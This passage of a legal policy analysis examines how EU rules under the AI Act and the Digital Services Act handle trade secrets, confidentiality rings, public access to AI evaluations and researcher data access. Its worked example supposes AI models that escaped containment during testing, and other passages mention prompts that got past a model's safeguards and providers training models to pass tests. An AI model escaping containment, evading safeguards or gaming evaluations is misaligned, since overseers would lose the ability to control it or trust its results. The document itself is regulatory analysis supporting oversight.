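Margoni and King would apply the model to the public summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. A provider would publish its main data sources but give the authorities the exact composition of its proprietary datasets, with a declaration for each secret it claimed. They also propose a public register of anonymised decisions on secrecy claims, to discourage companies from exaggerating. The register would help, but so few companies train the largest models that a detailed entry could identify the provider. Entries would probably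 have to be as general as "code for filtering training data: claim accepted".

### Whether the reasoning fits AI supervision

How far the judgment applies here depends on who wants to read the document. The AI Office hardly needs the judgment, because Article 91 already obliges providers to answer its requests. A copyright holder who wants to know whether a provider trained a model on their books is in much the same position as CK, since both need information to enforce their own rights. Margoni and King mainly have this situation in mind. A provider facing a fine also has a strong claim to see the document, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives it access to its file.

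A member of the scientific panel has no such personal right. The panel needs documents to advise the AI Office, and the AI Act already requires the Office to consider whether access is necessary and proportionate. The Court's method would still improve the procedure. The Court wanted the decision-maker to weigh the interests "in full knowledge of the facts", which means reading the disputed information first. The AI Office makes its main decision on a panel request before the provider has sent anything. It could instead obtain the document, read it and then decide whether the three panel members may see it.

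The decision-maker is also less neutral under the AI Act than in CK's case, where the authority had to decide between a customer and a company. The Commission investigates AI providers, uses their documents as evidence and decides which passages are secret. It may be tempted to disclose whatever supports its case, or to protect too much to stay on good terms with providers. Under EU competition law, a hearing officer decides such disputes, but the AI rules create no equivalent, so a provider that disagrees with the Commission has to go to court.

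Gauci reads the judgment as a sign that EU law now presumes disclosure when fundamental rights are at stake, and Margoni and King argue for a presumption of transparency that a company could rebut. Both positions go further than the Court did. The Court rejected an automatic preference for secrecy because each case needs its own assessment, and the same reasoning would rule against an automatic preference for disclosure. A rebuttable presumption might be compatible with case-by-case assessment, but the judgment does not establish one.

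The Court also left practical questions open. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the ruling is likely to create uncertainty about when and how companies should consult the authority, and more work for the authorities. For AI models, delay is the larger problem. More than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the Court's ruling, and after that long most details of an AI model would have lost their commercial value.

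### How a provider proves that something is secret

Gauci wanted companies to have 30 days to substantiate a claim of secrecy. A year later, the European Commission adopted a procedure in Article 9 of Regulation 2026/1755, but it set no standard deadline. The Commission may require the owner of a document to:

- mark the parts it considers confidential, and name the people or companies to whom they relate;
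- give reasons for each claim;
- supply a version with the secrets blacked out;
- describe briefly what is under each redaction, without giving away the secret.

If the owner does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This should discourage providers from marking every page "secret", because they would have to justify each marking. The short descriptions also let readers tell whether a redaction covers a supplier's name or a failed safety test.

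The Commission may disagree that information is secret, or accept that it is but find an "overriding interest" in disclosing it. Either way, it must tell the owner what it intends to disclose and allow a week for objections. If the owner objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least another week away. The owner can use that time to ask the EU's General Court for an interim order, much as under the AKZO rules.

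Article 9 requires the Commission to give reasons only when it overrides an objection. If it accepts an exaggerated claim, it need not explain why, and people outside the case are unlikely to find out. Margoni and King's register would be most useful in these cases.

The procedure's basic ban on disclosure covers only documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. The information requests of August and October 2026 came before any such proceedings, so the replies depend on Article 78 of the AI Act for protection. If the Commission opens proceedings and adds the replies to its file, it can ask the providers to mark their secrets, because that power extends to any document in the file.

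### The confidentiality ring

A provider may see the Commission's file after receiving the preliminary findings against it. Its own staff get the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. The full file goes to a confidentiality ring, a closed group of named outside advisers who may read unredacted documents but may not show them to the provider. Article 8 of the regulation in effect provides for such a ring, though it uses the phrase "terms of disclosure" instead.

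The members are outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the accused provider has hired. The Commission must know their names in advance. It decides how long they have access and may let them read some or all of the documents only on its premises. They may use what they read only to defend the provider in that case, or in related proceedings under the AI Act.

The ring exists because a provider cannot defend itself properly against evidence it has not seen. The Commission may also have overlooked a document that helps the provider, and only someone working for the defence has a strong reason to look for it. But the resulting access is unequal, because a technical expert working for an accused provider can normally read all of its competitors' documents in the file, whereas a rapporteur on the scientific panel must justify each request.

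If members join the accused provider or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, both they and the accused provider must report the terms of the job to the Commission. The members must also give assurances that they no longer have access to the confidential documents and will continue to keep them secret.

This rule requires notice of the job but does not ban it. If an engineer in the ring read a rival's training records and joined another AI developer 18 months after the case closed, the Commission would find out but could not stop the move. The regulation does not require the Commission to warn the rival, and it sets no penalty for breaking the terms. A lawyer who leaked a document could lose the right to practise, but a machine-learning engineer usually has no professional licence that could be revoked.

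The Commission can keep a document from the confidentiality ring, or black out part of it, only in exceptional circumstances. It must find that the likely harm to the owner outweighs the document's importance for the defence. Model weights would be an obvious candidate for withholding, since the accused provider would rarely need a copy of a competitor's model to answer the charges.

The exception may also have to protect complainants. A company that builds products on a provider's model can complain to the Commission about that provider. Uuk warned that the provider might retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access, and asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final regulation does not mention complainants' identities. The ring's duty of silence offers some protection, but Stanley Adams's case showed how much harm can follow when a company's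 lawyer identifies the informant.

The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, although the Commission may disclose them if it needs them to prove a breach. It is unclear whether a report by an appointed evaluator counts as an internal document. If the preliminary findings mention the report, the provider should get at least a redacted copy. If the findings leave out a report because it found no problem, that report would help the provider's defence more but might be harder to obtain.

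### One document, from delivery to defence

Suppose the Commission has opened proceedings against Provider A because its models escaped during testing. A competitor, Provider B, offers the Commission its 40-page manual on containing models as an example of good practice.

1. On 1 April, B sends the manual. The Commission tells B that A's advisers may read it. Under Article 9, B has agreed to this by supplying the manual voluntarily.
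2. By 22 April, the deadline the Commission has set, B marks 15 pages as secret. Ten explain how its software detects an escape, four list past incidents and one names its cloud supplier. B gives reasons for everything except the supplier's name.
3. On 6 May, the Commission accepts the claim for the ten pages on detection. It tells B that it intends to disclose the other five. B has not justified secrecy for the supplier's name, and A needs the incident list to argue that escapes were common in the industry.
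4. On 11 May, B objects to disclosing the incident list.
5. On 20 May, the Commission notifies B of a reasoned decision to disclose the list from 27 May. B decides not to go to court.
6. On 1 June, the Commission sends A its preliminary findings, which cite the manual. A asks for the file, and its staff receive the manual with ten pages blacked out.
7. On 11 June, two outside lawyers and an engineer get access to the full file, including all 40 pages of the manual.
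8. On 22 June, A's reply is due, if the Commission has allowed only the minimum of 21 days.

The engineer notices from the ten hidden pages that B's software would have missed the same escape that A's did. This could be A's best argument, but the engineer is not allowed to tell A about it. A's lawyers can use it in the reply, but only in a section that A does not see. A would then be relying on a technical argument that its own engineers could not check.

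Within a week of getting access, the advisers could ask the Commission to admit another specialist if they needed one to confirm the point. The Commission may agree only exceptionally, if admitting one is indispensable to A's defence. Meanwhile, the advisers would have 11 days to read the file and finish the reply. A could ask for more time, but only before the deadline and with reasons.

### What industry wanted changed

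CCIA Europe objected to much of this procedure when the Commission consulted on its draft in spring 2026.

| CCIA Europe's request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Give outsiders access to the file only if they need to know | The ring still gets the whole file without redactions |
| More than a week to object to a disclosure, with extensions in complex cases | One week |
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft |
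| Exceptions to the 50-page limit on the answer | No exceptions, but supporting evidence in annexes does not count |

A need-to-know test would protect the owners of documents, but if the Commission applied it, the Commission would be choosing which evidence its opponent could search. CCIA Europe requested the test under the heading of procedural fairness and rights of defence, although the main effect would be to weaken the defence of an accused provider. Its members could be either document owners or accused providers. A narrower test for the most dangerous material, such as weights and source code, would have been easier to justify, and the Commission can get close to that by using its exception.

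The association was right about the one-week deadline for objections. A provider with 300 disputed passages would have to deal with 60 every working day. The Commission can extend deadlines it sets itself, but the regulation fixes this one, so the Commission probably can't extend it. It could avoid the problem by sending its notices in batches.

The 50-page limit matters less, because the regulation allows up to 4,700 characters a page, which gives a provider room for nearly 40,000 words.

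### What the public may learn

An appointed evaluator who published findings without permission could breach professional secrecy, so the public mostly has to rely on the Commission to release them. The scientific panel's secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, except where this would reveal secrets, but nobody has a similar duty to publish evaluations.

Uuk asked the Commission to publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation, with legitimate trade secrets removed. He argued that without one, journalists, civil society and the European Parliament could not judge how well the Commission was enforcing the Act. He also wanted a formal way for outside researchers and affected companies to submit evidence. The final regulation includes neither proposal.

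Some findings may become public in other ways. The Commission can ask companies to mark the secrets in its decisions, which suggests that it expects to publish at least some of those decisions. But if an evaluation finds no problem, or the provider quietly fixes one, the public may never hear about the findings.

EU citizens and residents can also request the documents under Regulation 1049/2001. The regulation's exceptions protect commercial interests, investigations and court proceedings, among other things. An institution normally has to examine each document before relying on an exception, but for some kinds of file the courts let it presume that disclosure would do harm.

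In December 2024 the European Commission wrote a list of such presumptions into its rules of procedure. The list covers competition cases, procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and "comparable administrative procedures". It does not name the AI Act, but the Commission could easily argue that an AI investigation is comparable. Anyone requesting an evaluation report would then have to show an overriding public interest in its disclosure without having read it.

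Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that no court had recognised a presumption for either of the two digital laws when the Commission adopted the list. The environmental law group ClientEarth challenged the new rules in court in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

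The closest precedent for AI evaluations concerns the social media platform X. In 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for the report that the Digital Services Act required X to write on the risks of its service. The Commission refused, relying on a general presumption that disclosure would cause harm. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found this was maladministration, but the Commission had already rejected her recommendation to assess the report individually.

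The Ombudsman relied heavily on the Digital Services Act's requirement that platforms publish their risk reports. The AI Act has no such rule for evaluations, so this part of her reasoning would not help someone asking to see an AI evaluation. Her other arguments apply more widely. The Commission had described the wish to check X's compliance as a private interest, and she replied that the public has a growing interest in knowing about the risks of such services.

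The Commission also argued that, if X did not respond when consulted, Commission officials would have to judge themselves which passages were commercially sensitive. The Ombudsman answered that EU law requires institutions to make that judgment, and the Court asked the same of the authority in CK's case. The argument would be even weaker for an AI provider's documents if the Commission had already obtained redacted versions under Article 9, since it could use them as a starting point for publication.

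Courts have upheld refusals to release documents in some recent cases. In *Edward William Batchelor v European Commission* (2026), the EU General Court considered a request for documents about the decision to bring ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok, under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance had challenged that decision in court. Comte (2026) reports in *ByteDance’s lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges* that the judges held that the exception for court proceedings covered the documents. A provider that sued over an evaluation might therefore keep the evidence from the public for longer, even if it contained no trade secrets.

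In another case, the General Court put BioNTech's commercial interests ahead of public access to technical data on its COVID-19 vaccine. Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* calls that outcome rare and notes that an appeal is pending. A training recipe would probably deserve the same protection, but a short statement of an evaluator's findings is much harder to describe as a trade secret.

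For the model that might help an amateur hack a hospital, the Commission could name the version it tested, state whether the safeguards were on, and report how much further an untrained person got with the model's help. A competitor would not learn how to build the model from any of this. The Commission should leave out the exact questions that got past the safeguards, even if the provider did not object to publishing them, because criminals could use them.

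## Researchers and experts under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, governs online services in the EU. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. The European Commission may appoint experts to examine these companies' databases and algorithms, and the experts must keep what they learn secret. Academic researchers approved by a national authority can obtain internal data for their own projects and must publish their results. To protect its trade secrets, a company can object to a researcher's request, but it has no such procedure against the Commission's experts.

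The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That status carries the DSA's heaviest duties, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with them for ChatGPT.

### Experts appointed by the Commission

Under Article 72, in the text adopted by the Council of the EU, the Commission may order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. It may appoint outside experts and auditors to help, or specialists from national authorities if those authorities agree. During an inspection, the experts may also question the company's key staff.

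Article 84 imposes professional secrecy on everyone involved, expressly including the experts and auditors appointed under Article 72, so there is no need to establish whether Article 339 of the Treaty covers them.

A company that defies an order under Article 72 risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Commission can often ask for the same material under Article 40, which entitles it to data and to an explanation of how a company designed and tested its algorithms. Because a breach of Article 40 carries a fine of up to 6% of turnover, the Commission has good reason to use Article 40 where it can.

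The DSA restricts how the Commission may use data from Article 40 requests and information from inspections, but it has no equally clear restriction on the use of what experts learn under Article 72. An expert who later joins a competitor therefore poses much the same problem as an evaluator appointed under the AI Act.

### How a researcher gets internal data

Article 40 gives researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks. In the DSA this term covers harms such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections and threats to public security or users' mental health. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure:

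1. The researcher applies to the national authority in the country where the company has its EU base. They can also apply through the authority in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on.
2. The authority in the company's country has 80 working days to send the company a "reasoned request" or tell the researcher why it cannot. It may take longer if it gives reasons.
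3. The authority publishes an overview of the request, including the research topic, the data and the terms of access.
4. The company has 15 days from receiving the request to ask for changes.
5. The authority decides on those changes within another 15 days.
6. A company that disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation.
7. The company gives the researcher access by the date in the request, along with any documentation needed to understand the data.

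To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the project. They must show that they need the data and can keep it secure. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

#### The objection and the alternative data

A company can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if giving access would cause "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

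A company that objects must also propose another way to provide the data, or offer other data that is "appropriate and sufficient for the purpose of the request". The authority then considers whether the company has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the existing terms of access reduce the danger.

According to the delegated regulation's preamble, commercial considerations are a reason to change how the researcher gets the data, for example by adding security requirements, but not grounds for automatic refusal. The company has to make its case before the authority decides, whereas the AI Office, when it assesses a request from the scientific panel, has to guess what an AI provider would call secret.

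#### Secure processing environments

For sensitive data, the authority can require a secure processing environment, a computer system in which researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. The operator must give each researcher a separate account and enough computing power for the project. It must also keep logs that identify who had access.

The AI Act's evaluation rules let the Commission have some logging switched off, so that a provider cannot train its model to pass the next test. That danger hardly arises under the Digital Services Act, because a platform cannot change past records without falsifying them.

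The logs could still help a platform that wanted to influence the public debate. The platform may run the environment itself, and if it can see every analysis, it could work out the findings months before publication and prepare its reply. An independent operator would avoid this, and the delegated regulation allows the authority to choose one.

#### Mediation

Mediation gives the company another chance to negotiate, but the authority does not have to take part. The company pays the full cost. The parties have 20 working days from the request to agree on a mediator and begin mediation, which can last up to 40 working days. The authority may invite the researcher to join. If the parties fail to agree, the authority's decision stands.

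If every stage took the maximum time, about 33 weeks would pass between the application and the end of mediation. The authority's first decision would take 16 of those weeks and mediation 13. The delegated regulation does not specify whether the company must give access during mediation.

The company can also go to court at any time. Matheson, an Irish law firm, notes that if a company believes a researcher is not entitled to any data, it may need to challenge the request under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, within tight time limits.

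### A request to OpenAI

Suppose a media researcher suspects that a change to ChatGPT's search function has led it to cite fewer local newspapers, and in 2027 asks for the results of OpenAI's tests comparing the old version with the new one. The delegated regulation lists such tests among the examples of data that researchers can request.

OpenAI objects that the test results would reveal how it ranks sources, and offers monthly citation totals for each newspaper instead. Those totals might not be enough, because citations also rise and fall with the news. The authority could reject the offer and order OpenAI to put the full test results in a secure environment. The researcher could then publish the finding that citations of local newspapers had fallen by 30%, without describing the ranking method.

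A researcher who wanted to know whether ChatGPT could help an amateur hack a hospital would have more difficulty. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission accepted that argument, researchers could ask for more data. But Article 40 gives them access to data, and it would be hard to interpret that as a right to test a version of the model without its safeguards.

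### Experience since October 2025

It is still unclear how many researchers have applied for internal data, or how often companies have objected on trade secret grounds. Many of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so much of the work falls to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes a survey of 116 researchers about their needs and the barriers they faced. The survey took place in the second quarter of 2025, before the procedure took effect, so it is evidence of interest rather than of how the system works.

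When Matheson described the procedure, the Irish regulator had apparently not yet issued a reasoned request, though the firm expected one soon. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that by September 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, was using its status as a vetted researcher to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. AlgorithmWatch wants to know whether these summaries threaten media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites.

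The Commission's clearest enforcement decision on researcher access concerns Article 40(12), which lets researchers ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service, without vetting by the national authority. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. In October 2025 it had also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access to public data.

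These cases matter to researchers but provide little guidance on trade secrets, because a post that anyone can read is not secret. X's fine was also a small part of the Commission's fines under the DSA. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts the total at €870 million, of which 86% fell on the online marketplaces AliExpress and Temu.

A company may also be able to limit access without mentioning trade secrets, by interpreting "data" narrowly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the word, and argues that platforms exploit this by treating it as if it meant only aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. Researchers have a good answer, since the delegated regulation's examples of data include individual users' exposure to content and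 records of how companies moderate posts. Researchers may also request data missing from the catalogues that companies must publish, but they have to know or guess that it exists.

A researcher whose approved request goes unanswered depends mainly on the regulators. EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue the largest platforms for breaching the DSA (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Scott reports that on 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on the Act's performance. Researchers could use it to ask for regular figures on applications, objections and delays.

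### Why appointed experts face no trade secret objection

| | Experts appointed by the Commission | Vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The Commission | The researcher, within the study of systemic risks |
| What they can examine | Databases and algorithms, with explanations from the company | The data described in the request |
| Trade secret objection | No special procedure | The company may ask for changes, and the national authority decides |
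| Main source of confidentiality | Article 84 | The terms of access, which can include a non-disclosure agreement |
| Use for other purposes | Not expressly forbidden by Article 72 | Forbidden |
| Publication | The Commission decides | The researcher must publish the results |

The duty of secrecy makes it easier to justify giving appointed experts deep access, but it does not fully explain why companies cannot object. Members of the AI Act's scientific panel also owe professional secrecy, yet the AI Office still weighs trade secrets before it lets them see a document.

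The bigger difference is who seeks the information. An expert under Article 72 helps the Commission use a power it already has. If a company could exclude the expert by claiming a trade secret, the Commission's officials could still examine the same database, though less competently. A panel request can start with the experts themselves, so the AI Office has to decide whether the information should be requested at all.

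The company can still go to court. Article 72 allows only "necessary actions", so the company could argue that the Commission did not need its entire source code to check one recommendation system. But going to court is slower and more expensive than objecting to a national authority.

It is less clear whether Article 84 also binds vetted researchers. The article covers "any other natural or legal person involved", which could include someone who receives data under Article 40. If it does, researchers could still publish their conclusions, but would have to leave out information that professional secrecy protects. The terms of access would usually require much the same.

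### What researchers gain from narrower access

Researchers see less than appointed experts and have to wait longer. If an expert finds something odd in one database, they can ask the Commission to order access to another, while a researcher may have to file a new application, which the authority has another 80 working days to consider.

Researchers choose their own questions and must publish their findings as a condition of access under the DSA, subject to the rights and interests of the service's users. That condition does not mention the company's interests, which the authority protects through the terms of access. A company therefore has no general right to approve a researcher's paper, whereas OpenAI has such a right under its published contracts with outside evaluators.

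A non-disclosure agreement could weaken this advantage. The authority may take proposed agreements into account when it sets the terms, and a company might propose one that lets it review the paper for trade secrets. A short review limited to marking specific secrets would be reasonable, but the authority should refuse to give the company a right to approve the conclusions, because that would defeat the purpose of the procedure.

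Publication by researchers also provides a check on the regulator. If the Commission's experts find a serious problem and the Commission decides not to act, the experts' duty of secrecy may prevent them from disclosing either fact. A researcher who finds the same problem can publish it, so that others can ask why the Commission did not act.

### No researcher track in the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of the researcher track, so a researcher cannot use the Act to obtain a provider's internal test results for their own project. They can seek a place on the scientific panel or an appointment as an evaluator, but would then be working for the regulator. They can also sign a contract with the provider, if it is willing.

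As a result, a university researcher with no duties to the EU institutions may have a stronger claim to a platform's data than a panel member has to an AI provider's data. If the researcher meets the DSA's conditions, the national authority must issue the request, and the company must substantiate any claim that access would endanger its secrets. The panel member needs the support of a third of the panel and the consent of the AI Office. However, the AI Office must answer within two weeks, while the national authority has 80 working days.

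Legislators would have reasons to be more cautious with AI providers than with platforms. Much of the data that researchers want from platforms describes what users saw and did, and a competitor could not build a rival service from it. A training recipe or a set of weights is far more valuable to a thief. But this is not true of most internal test reports or incident records, which a researcher could read in a secure environment under terms like the DSA's.
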